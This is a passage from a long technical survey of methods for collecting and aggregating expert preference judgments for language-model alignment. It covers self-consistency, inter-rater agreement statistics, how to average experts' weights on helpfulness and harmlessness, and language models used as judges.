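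If every answer has the same reliability r, the chance that a triple forms a cycle is r × (1 − r), exactly half the chance that a repeated answer changes. An evaluator with 80% reliability would produce cycles in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for guessing. Comparing the two rates can therefore show whether an evaluator's ranking shifted between sessions. Someone who gives one coherent ranking on Monday and a different, equally coherent one on Thursday will show few cycles but many changed answers.

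A cycle that recurs whenever the study repeats the queries suggests that the evaluator switches criteria. A physician could compare A with M and M with B by helpfulness, but A with B by harmlessness, which would produce the cycle in the example each time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to this switching. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a mixture of coherent rankings can produce cycles in the choices of language models. If the cycles disappear when evaluators answer a separate question about each objective, the overall question caused them.

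Ties need separate treatment, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. An evaluator who calls X and Y tied, and Y and Z tied, can therefore prefer X to Z without being inconsistent. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined several people's judgments and found that over 90% of triples without ties were consistent, compared with 32% of triples with at least two ties.

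A halving search may never reveal a cycle. In the seven-query example, every query compared the most harmless model with another mixture, so the evaluator never compared all three pairs within any set of three configurations.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Psychologists have long doubted that people always hold a preference before they are asked for it. The discussion so far has assumed that they do, and has treated instability as error around that preference. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. No single ranking of the bets explains both answers. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The conflicts that Bansal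 and colleagues found between ratings and comparisons of the same responses may be a modern example.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and were answering to be cooperative. Such answers are now called non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to AI feedback, and sort answers into four categories:

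- **Non-attitude.** The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preference.** The person forms a judgment on the spot, and different considerations stand out each time. Another annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the next time.
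- **Measurement artifact.** The task itself fails, for example because the person misreads it. A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
- **Genuine preference.** The answer reflects the person's values, although these may still be unsettled.

They recommend discarding non-attitudes, improving the questions behind constructed preferences, repairing the task when there are artifacts, and keeping genuine preferences.

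Their evidence comes from PluriHarms and PRISM, the public dataset of rated AI responses. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs and finds 54.9% inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs contained prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. In 29.2% of the 281 pairs they considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

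The researchers classified only 44 cases from PRISM, which they had selected because the scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine but unsettled. The sample excludes everyone who answered consistently, so we can't conclude that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, partly because the researchers used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible.

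The data are also ratings, so they are subject to Bradley's "rubber yardstick" problem. An annotator might rate the same greeting 50 one day, meaning "nothing special", and 100 the next, meaning "nothing wrong", yet always prefer it to a rude one. Comparisons avoid this problem, so the rates of inconsistency may not apply to them.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that extra parameters in the Bradley–Terry model can already account for inconsistent answers. One version, described in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), multiplies the gap between two configurations' latent scores by α, a measure of the evaluator's reliability. An α of 1 leaves the ordinary model unchanged, so with a gap of 1 the evaluator chooses the better configuration 73% of the time. An α of 0 gives 50%, and an α of −1 gives 27%, as if the evaluator had misread the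 question and picked the worse configuration. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also present methods that estimate evaluators' reliability together with the latent scores.

This answers much of the concern about non-attitudes. Someone with no preference gives answers that look random, and the model can learn to ignore them. But one reliability score per person isn't enough, because a paediatrician may be reliable about fevers and guess about heart medicines. In PluriHarms, the topic of a prompt explained over four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as the annotator's identity did. A model could also estimate each person's reliability on each topic, but it would need more answers from each person.

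Constructed preferences are harder for a noise model to handle. If one phrasing leads experts to favour the exact dose and another leads them to favour the pharmacist, a model fitted only to answers from the first phrasing will give an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong thing as answers accumulate. A model fitted to both can measure the effect of wording, but it can't determine which phrasing the hospital should care about. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that this calls for a decision about the question, but that decision depends on first collecting answers to both phrasings, and a noise model is a sensible way to analyse them.

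How to treat a coin-flip answer also depends on what the expert was asked. If an expert has no overall preference between two configurations, either will do for that expert. But if the expert can't tell which is more harmful, one may still be much more dangerous than the other, so the hospital should ask someone else.

When they removed the less consistent annotators, 18.6% of majority judgments about whether a prompt was harmful reversed. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, which they see as evidence that inconsistency biases the ratings instead of averaging out.

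But they measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on the same topic would therefore look inconsistent. Each simulated majority also came from only five annotators, so some would have changed with any change of panel. They report in an appendix that the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering people this way improves a trained preference model.

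### Fitting the checks into a study

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Meeting both targets requires each person to judge about 200 items or more. At the suggested rate, an expert who answers 100 queries would see only five to eight repeats. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency, since 14 matching answers out of 20 would give a confidence interval of 48% to 85% for the rate of matching answers.

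Pooling answers across experts makes a small study more informative. If eight experts each answer ten plain repeats, ten with the sides swapped and ten with the question reworded, the study has 80 answers of each kind. That would give it about a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 68% to 48%. The 30 extra queries would take each expert 75 minutes at MedArena's average pace, and would ideally be answered in a second session some days later.

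The study should repeat pairs from the whole range, because the pairs a search chooses near its end are close to ties and would make any expert look unreliable. A few repeats should be easy, such as M against C. An expert who often changes their answer on easy pairs is probably guessing or not paying attention, while one who changes only on close pairs may just need an "unsure" option. To check for cycles, the study can choose eight configurations in advance and have each expert compare all 28 pairs. It needs these answers anyway to estimate the latent scores.

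Dropping the experts who do badly is risky, because they may have different views about harm as well as noisier answers. The hospital should talk to them first and report the frontier both with and without their answers.

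## Checking whether experts agree with one another

Two paediatricians can each answer a query the same way every time and still disagree with each other, with one always preferring the exact paracetamol dose and the other always preferring the referral to a pharmacist. One of them may have overlooked the risk of double-strength syrup, which the hospital can point out. They may also both see the risk but weigh it differently, in which case neither is mistaken and someone must decide whose priorities the model will follow. Inter-rater agreement statistics measure how much experts disagree, but they don't show which of these explains the disagreement.

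### Three statistics

Raw agreement is the share of expert pairs that give the same answer. If three experts compare two reports and two of them choose the first, one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on that comparison is 33%.

People who guess also agree sometimes. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two answers are equally common, people who guess agree 50% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so raw agreement of 71.4% gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is for two people, and Fleiss's is for larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can be used when some answers are missing.

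The intraclass correlation is for ratings. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the experts or unexplained variation. Suppose one paediatrician rates three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another rates the same answers 3, 4 and 5. The answers' average ratings are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The experts' average ratings are 2 and 4, which have a variance of 2. Nothing is left unexplained, so

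intraclass correlation = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0) = 0.33

### Why the figures can't go on one scale

If those two paediatricians compared the answers in pairs instead of rating them, they would agree every time and their kappa would rise to 1, because a comparison ignores how strict each expert is. *DisaBench* (2026) reports a similar result for four people who rated prompts for harm to disabled people. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

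Experts can agree on the general level of quality but disagree about which outputs are better. Physicians in *DischargeBench* (2026) rated most simulated conversations 4 or 5 but couldn't reliably rank them, so comparisons would probably have shown disagreement.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments as both comparisons and ratings. To test the two formats fairly, it converted each person's answers in each format into a ranking. The correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, so agreement was modestly higher for comparisons.

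Raw agreement figures can also mislead, because chance agreement falls as the number of possible answers rises. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), clinicians sorted cases into four levels of urgency and agreed 63.1% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.502, higher than the 0.428 from 71.4% agreement on two options.

When experts give nearly all items the same answer, kappa can be low even if they almost always agree. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because annotators who accept pairs at those rates would be expected to agree just as often by chance.

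Some researchers therefore report Gwet's AC1, which makes a smaller correction for chance when one answer dominates. But AC1 can be high even when experts often disagree about the rarer answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged the correctness of 908 items from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. These figures imply that about 11% of the judgments were the rarer answer, and that when one scientist gave it, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Experts judging harmlessness could likewise agree on nearly all the safe answers and disagree about most of the dangerous ones. A study should report agreement on the dangerous ones separately.

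### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly the model explains its limits and when to seek professional help). They had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and didn't know which model had written each answer.

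The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm. By a common convention, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

The values are low partly because few of the answers were harmful. A 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists' average ratings were 3.94, 4.32 and 4.73. When answers differ little in severity, even small disagreements between psychiatrists make up most of the variance.

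The psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every topic and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far the three ratings typically lay from their average. This was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

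In interviews, the experts described different clinical philosophies. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving them away. Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted models to be explicit about their limits.

The effect is clearest on the boundaries scale. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A had given a 4. Expert C gave high marks only if the model said that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A gave them if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

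The wording of this scale may have caused much of the gap, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement couldn't resolve such differences. A score of 4 requires both a clear statement of the model's role and a referral when one is needed. A score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that refers the user to a doctor without saying that it comes from an AI fits neither. If the psychiatrists had rated the disclaimer and the referral separately, they would probably have agreed much more on each, while still disagreeing about how much a disclaimer matters.

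The paper also misreads Expert C's harm ratings by treating high scores as signs of more harm, and it describes Expert C as the most worried of the three. Since 5 means no harm, Expert C considered the answers less harmful than the other two did, but was the strictest about empathy and boundaries. With only three raters, it is hard to tell whether a rater's scores reflect a clinical philosophy or personal habits. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

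### Sixteen readers of research reports

Agreement was higher in a much larger study of comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people to compare long reports written by AI research systems. The paper describes them as experts, although they were required to have a master's degree and skill in critical reading, not expertise in each report's subject. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs and chose the better report overall, with no ties allowed. They considered relevance to the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence, but the instructions set no fixed weights for these.

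Raw agreement was 71.4%, which gives the kappa of 0.428 calculated above. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

The researchers' procedures could have raised or lowered these figures. They kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder. But they trained the experts until they matched at least 80% of the researchers' answers on 20 practice pairs, and they reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. Wang and colleagues filtered their 2025 data more directly. They collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most, so any agreement figure calculated afterwards would be too high.

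As with one person's repeated answers, 71.4% agreement could come from occasional mistakes on every pair or from guessing on some of them. A majority vote helps only with the mistakes. Experts would agree about this often if each had an 83% chance of being right on every pair, or if they were all certain about 43% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Using three experts per pair wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three would agree on about 57% of pairs in either case. With five experts, 3–2 splits would occur on 20% of pairs in the first case and 36% in the second, so it is worth having a larger panel judge a sample of pairs.

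### Agreement on helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues reported the best-known early figure, about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on roughly 320 examples, and called it poor. This figure does not measure agreement among experts. The screened contractors who labelled data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* (2023) agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons.

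A newer study, in which several clinicians judged each pair of answers, is closer to what a hospital needs. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) asked six licensed mental health clinicians to compare two models' answers to 100 posts from people seeking support. The clinicians judged each pair on safety, five therapeutic qualities such as empathy, and overall preference, and they could call a tie.

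Fleiss's kappa was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. With ties excluded, clinicians matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on safety and 65.5% on overall preference. For overall preference, a rule that always chose the more popular model would have done better, matching the panel's majority 70.3% of the time.

Physicians comparing answers in their own specialties agreed somewhat more. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on five criteria. Weighted kappa, which counts near-agreement as partial agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria, including accuracy and clinical usefulness, but only 0.09 on how easily a reader could verify the answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 on the same statistic for two general datasets, so expertise doesn't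 guarantee much more agreement.

### Disagreement about scores and about weights

Beikzadeh's clinicians agreed more about safety than about which answer was better overall. We would expect this if they saw roughly the same risks but gave them different weights. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers also agreed more on separate questions than on an overall one. Researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of answers to the separate questions but less than 80% of answers to the overall one. Neither result proves that different weights were the cause, because people answering an overall question can also consider qualities that no separate question covers.

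The distinction matters because disagreement about scores changes the frontier. In the four-configuration example, suppose half the experts score M's harmlessness at 0.45 and the other half at −0.10, with all other scores the same. By the second group's scores, A beats M on both objectives, so M is off the frontier. The average score of 0.175 keeps M on the frontier, even though half the panel sees no reason to choose it. The experts disagree about how M's answers would affect patients, so more evidence could resolve the disagreement.

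Disagreement about weights leaves the frontier alone and changes only which point each expert favours. Suppose two experts accept all the scores, but one gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3:

| | Expert with weight 0.7 | Expert with weight 0.3 | Averaged weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Both experts rank M second, but averaging their weights puts M last and ties A and B for first, even though each is one expert's last choice of the three. A slightly uneven panel would break the tie, but the winner would still be some experts' last choice. With six experts at 0.7 and four at 0.3, the average weight is 0.54, and the hospital would deploy A, which the four rank last.

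The winner changes if the hospital instead chooses the configuration that is best for its least satisfied expert. It then picks M, which gives both experts 0.45, while A and B each leave one of them with 0.30. The hospital can't determine which rule is right by collecting more data about the models.

### What a study can do about it

**More experts** make an average more reliable. If one expert's ratings have an intraclass correlation of ICC, the average of k experts has a reliability of

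k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

In Jafari's study, the average rating for severity of harm has a reliability of 0.41 with three psychiatrists, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. Beikzadeh and colleagues paid their clinicians $300 an hour. At that rate and MedArena's average pace, 100 comparisons would cost $3,750 with three experts and $17,500 with 14. More experts would make the average more precise, but A and B would still tie if half the experts had weights of 0.7 and half had 0.3.

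**Clearer criteria** often raise agreement on scores. In *DistressBench* (2026), three clinicians had a kappa of about 0.03 when judging whether each turn of a conversation was safe, and about 0.64 when judging the final turns of the same conversations against specific criteria, though the specific questions may have been easier. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), researchers rewrote their criteria after a first round, and agreement on whether an answer advised against a treatment rose from an alpha of 0.771 to 0.837, though on a different set of answers. But a criterion narrow enough for everyone to apply in the same way may leave out what the experts care about.

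Discussion can correct oversights, such as the missed warning about double-strength syrup. Jafari and colleagues object that prolonged discussion may lead experts to conform rather than judge independently, and that where no right answer exists, settling on one would require some experts to give up a defensible philosophy. This is a good argument against discussing weights until everyone agrees, but a weaker one against discussing facts. The study can limit the risk by keeping each expert's answers from both before and after the discussion.

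**A separate frontier for each expert or group** makes sense when experts still disagree about scores after discussing the facts. Each frontier needs its own set of queries, though, and small groups give uncertain scores. Experts who disagree only about weights can share one frontier, and the study then needs extra queries only to estimate each expert's weights. If the hospital can deploy more than one model, it could use A where the first expert's priorities fit the patients and B where the second's do. Each expert would then get 0.70 in their own setting, which no single configuration can give both of them.

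**A model with terms for each evaluator** falls between pooling everyone and treating everyone separately. For overall comparisons, it could be

P(expert e prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₑ × helpfulness gap + (1 − wₑ) × harmlessness gap)))

The latent scores are the same for all experts, but each expert has their own weight, wₑ. The software can start every wₑ near the panel's average and adjust it as that expert gives more answers, so it needs fewer answers than fitting a separate model for each expert would.

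For ratings, the extra term is usually the expert's leniency, which the model adds to the answer's score. In the example with ratings of 1, 2 and 3 against 3, 4 and 5, leniencies of −1 and +1 explain the whole disagreement. Adjusting for leniency is useful for ranking answers but risky for setting a safety limit, because the experts may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, and the model would count that as a difference in leniency. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that learn from individual experts' views, but didn't test any.

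The hospital can report the spread of expert opinion with very little work by listing, for each configuration, how many experts rank it first, how many rank it last, and the range of harmlessness scores they give it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and sending the cases they disagree about most to a person for review once the model is in use. Whoever is responsible for the decision still has to choose a model, since the spread doesn't determine which one to use.

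### Whether to average

The case for averaging is that a hospital usually has to deploy one model, and that individual experts' mistakes partly cancel out. Averaging also stops whoever runs the study from picking the expert they agree with. Even averaging weights can be justified, because the configuration with the highest average utility gives the experts the most total satisfaction, provided that a point of utility represents the same satisfaction for each of them. A and B each give the two experts a total utility of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for M.

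Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging experts' ratings can produce a view that no expert holds. On their boundaries scale, a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C average to 3, which describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist saw the answer that way. They also point out that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and which patients bear the risk.

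Each argument is right about a different kind of disagreement. Averaging scores is reasonable when experts understand the question in the same way and their errors are independent. Even then, someone should look into a lone warning of serious harm before averaging the scores, because one paediatrician in eight may have noticed the double-strength syrup that the other seven missed. This reason for averaging doesn't apply to weights when each expert's priorities are sincere and stable, because the differences between them aren't errors. The hospital should estimate each expert's weights separately, show which configuration each expert favours, and choose openly between a compromise such as M and a model that some of its experts like least.

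## Using language models in place of experts

Recruiting more experts makes scores more reliable but multiplies an already large cost. Beikzadeh and colleagues paid their clinicians $300 an hour. At that rate, the 30,586 queries that VB-EGE needs for four configurations would cost about $380,000. Using a language model to make the comparisons instead, as an "LLM judge", costs far less, and the model doesn't tire.

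Researchers have used language models in these searches to answer comparisons based on an expert's written priorities, to turn an expert's remarks into comparisons, or to run the conversation while other software searches. In the main examples of all three uses, the options' outcomes have already been measured, and the language model stands in only for the expert's preferences. A hospital choosing between configurations would spend most of its effort measuring outcomes. Estimating an expert's weights may take a few dozen queries, while measuring how helpful and harmless each configuration is can take thousands.

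### Choosing from written priorities

Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, had people describe what they wanted in ordinary prose and left a language model to pick from a long list. Their first method, LISTEN-U, works through a utility function:

1. The model reads the priorities and proposes a weight for each numerical measure.
2. Software rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 and finds the option with the highest weighted sum.
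3. The model sees that option's real figures and any text describing it, and revises the weights.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget of calls runs out.

In the example with a 94% harmlessness limit, the four mixtures scored (64%, 99%), (74%, 96%), (84%, 95%) and (90%, 93%) on usefulness and harmlessness. Equal weights select the third. If the model rates 95% harmlessness as too low and raises the weight on harmlessness to 0.6, the choice changes to the first, which is much less useful. No weights select the second, because it lies in a dent in the frontier, as M does.

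The other method, LISTEN-T, is a tournament. Software draws a random batch of options, the model picks the best one, and after several batches the model chooses among the winners. It needs no formula, so it could pick the second mixture. But the best option may never be drawn. The main tests used 24 batches of 32 options, plus a final. With 4,938 exam timetables to choose from, any particular timetable had only about a 14% chance of appearing in at least one batch, though there was an 82% chance that at least one of the expert's 11 favourites would appear.

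The tests covered those timetables, two flight searches and a choice of headphones. For each task, one experienced person wrote the priorities and ranked between 11 and 16 favourites. A method scored well if its pick was high on that list. All unlisted options shared one average rank, so an option that just missed the list counted the same as a terrible one. Both methods tended to beat random choice, equal weighting and a single prompt asking the model to rank everything.

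To predict when LISTEN-U will work, Jovine and colleagues calculate "concordance", the share of 10,000 random sets of weights that rank one of the person's favourites first. It was 0.34 for one flight search and 0.0015 for the timetables. When they removed the strict requirements from the headphones request, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and LISTEN-U improved significantly, while LISTEN-T did about equally well on both versions. Concordance can also be low because the random weights may be negative. The timetable prompt lists 11 measures, so only about one set in 2,000 has every sign right.

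Two other results help show whether the judge follows the expert's priorities. Four other people read the same priorities and made their own choices. The best did very well, but many of their top choices were not on the original person's list. This suggests, though from only four people, that a written description leaves many of a person's preferences unspecified. When the researchers deleted the priorities from the prompt, Llama 3.3 did worse in the tournament on all four tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no clear change in most settings, so its choices depended little on what the person had written. Anyone using a judge this way should also test it without the priorities, which takes no extra expert time.

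### Turning remarks into comparisons

Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, keep the expert in the loop but let them talk. Each round goes as follows:

1. The search chooses a batch of settings, at random the first time, and measures their outcomes.
2. A language model writes questions about the results, two per round in the main tests, and the expert answers in free text.
3. The model rereads all the answers so far and labels up to 64 pairs of outcomes with the one the expert would prefer.
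4. Software fits a Gaussian process to those labels and uses it to choose the next batch.

Suppose the physician writes, "Nothing under 94% harmless, and above that give me the most useful." That sentence ranks the third mixture first, then the second, the first and the fourth, so it determines the order of all six pairs, whereas one comparison would determine the order of only one. If labels are expensive, the software can request them a few at a time, choosing pairs with an extended version of EUBO, a rule that favours options that may be best. This helped most when the budget was small.

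Over eight rounds on ten simulated problems, including car design and indoor climate, LILO beat searches that received two exact comparisons or two exact utility values per round, though the other methods caught up in later rounds. One message per round could do as well as 8 to 16 comparisons. Language models that proposed the settings themselves sometimes started well but barely improved, so Kobalczyk and colleagues leave the search to the Gaussian process. They also found that having the model label pairs worked better than having it score each outcome. In one test closer to language model evaluation, LILO tuned four settings of a summarizing system by reading the summaries, and matched the best of the other methods.

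The tests used Llama 3.3 in place of a human expert. It was given a written description of the true utility function, and in the main tests the same model interpreted its answers. A real physician has no such description and may be vague or change their mind. The Gaussian process allows for mistakes in the labels but treats them as independent, although dozens of labels may rest on one sentence. If the language model misread the 94% limit as a mild preference, it would reverse all three labels involving the fourth mixture, and the search would move in the wrong direction with high confidence. Asking the expert to confirm a few of the inferred labels would catch this.

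### Running the conversation

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) leaves fewer decisions to the language model. The model translates a request such as "find a solution between 2 and 3" into a scalarization formula, a conventional solver finds the best option under that formula, and the model explains the result and asks the user for a reaction. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested the system on past assignments of orders to couriers. When asked for a balance between two earlier solutions, the system set weights of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.09 on pickup time, delivery delay and pickup delay, and the result fell between the two.

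Ceyhan compared the method with two established interactive methods, using a language model as the customer and a hidden formula to score its choices. When the formula was curved, the new method showed the customer fewer solutions on average (five to seven, compared with roughly 9 to 25 for the others) but led to a worse final choice on all four types of problem. On problems with three objectives and a linear formula, telling the customer to continue for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 out of 30 to 9 out of 30.

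Users can see the translation and correct it, but it is limited to the formulas the software accepts. The courier software accepted weighted sums and strict priorities, so a hospital using it could repeatedly ask for something between A and B and never see M.

### Measured outcomes and preferences in two layers

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing the ethics of autonomous systems such as firefighting drones. A test scenario might specify where the buildings and trees are. Like Lin and colleagues' method, SEED-SET uses one Gaussian process to model measured outcomes, such as fire damage and damage from chemical retardant, and another to model how much a stakeholder would value them. The second Gaussian process learns from GPT-4o's comparisons of pairs of scenarios. The prompt describes the task, gives the outcomes of both scenarios and states the stakeholder's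 criterion in words.

The search then looks for the next scenarios to test by maximizing

value of a test = information about outcomes + expected information about the utility + expected utility

The two information terms measure how much the test should reduce uncertainty in each layer. The last term steers the search towards scenarios the stakeholder would rate highly. The method picks two scenarios at a time, but one at a time is enough to show how the rule works. Here it is applied to two of the hospital's mixtures, with invented figures:

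| Mixture | Information about outcomes | Information about utility | Expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Barely tested | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **1.65** |

The first column is ½ ln(1 + uncertainty² / noise²). The measurement noise is 2 percentage points, and the uncertainty is 1 point for the first mixture and 6 for the second. The search tests the second mixture first, which cuts that mixture's uncertainty to 1.9 points and its value in the first column to 0.32. Even if nothing else changes, its total drops to 0.82, so the search tests the first mixture next. However, the rule adds information to utility, which have no common unit, so the choice depends on how utility is scaled. If every utility were doubled, the first mixture would have started with a total of 1.96 and the second with 1.85, and the search would have tested the first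 mixture first.

Parashar and colleagues tested the method on power grids, fire rescue and route planning, and report that it found up to twice as many optimal test cases as competing methods. The two layers mattered most on the larger grid, where a scenario has 40 settings but only four outcomes. A single Gaussian process mapping settings directly to preferences worked on the small grid but failed on the large one. In the fire tests, a search using only the two information terms did worst, one using only expected utility did better, and the full rule did best.

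The method also found different plans for a stakeholder who cared about serving neglected areas and one who cared about cost. In a further test, the prompt listed the concerns of four stakeholders and asked for a fair compromise. Deleting "cost" from one stakeholder's list, while it stayed on another's, moved the search towards more expensive plans that served neglected areas better. So the wording of the prompt set how much weight each concern received, a decision that a hospital should make openly.

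The evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for experts is weaker than it looks. Changing the model, the temperature or the wording left the final scores almost the same (averages of 5.23 to 5.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.56). But the researchers measured success with a formula they had written to match the criterion in the prompt, so this shows that language models can apply a stated rule, which a short program could also do. One of the rules can't come from a utility function. It prefers the plan with higher priority coverage, or the cheaper plan if their coverage is within 0.5. Plans with coverage of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and costs of 1, 2 and 3 then form a cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

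The two-layer structure is easy to apply to language models. The settings become a mixing coefficient or a prompt, the outcomes become the shares of useful and harmless answers, and the second layer can serve a new stakeholder without new measurements. The settings could also describe test questions, such as the child's age and the strength of the syrup, so that the search looks for questions where the model fails in ways the stakeholder cares about. However, measurement is no longer automatic, because a simulator can calculate fire damage but somebody has to judge whether an answer about paracetamol is dangerous. SEED-SET also assumes that the full list of outcomes is known in advance and that the stakeholder's criterion never changes.

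### How well judges match people

If a language model is to supply judgments in place of experts, its agreement with people matters, and the evidence for that agreement varies by objective. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used GPT-5-mini to decide which of two answers to a harmless but sensitive-sounding question was more helpful. One native speaker in each of three languages judged about 100 of the same pairs. Kappa between the model and the speaker was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. This is closer agreement than most expert panels reach among themselves. But the figures cover only helpfulness, and because only one person judged the pairs in each language, we don't know how well two people would have agreed on them.

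Safety looks different. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models answer yes or no to six questions about each response. Some responses gave advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and others dealt with violence, crime and similar topics. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the judges in English, with raw agreement in brackets:

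| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed on the safety of regulated advice no more than expected by chance, partly because they defined safety differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all, much as one of Jafari's psychiatrists insisted on a disclaimer. Medical advice probably resembles this column more than the other one.

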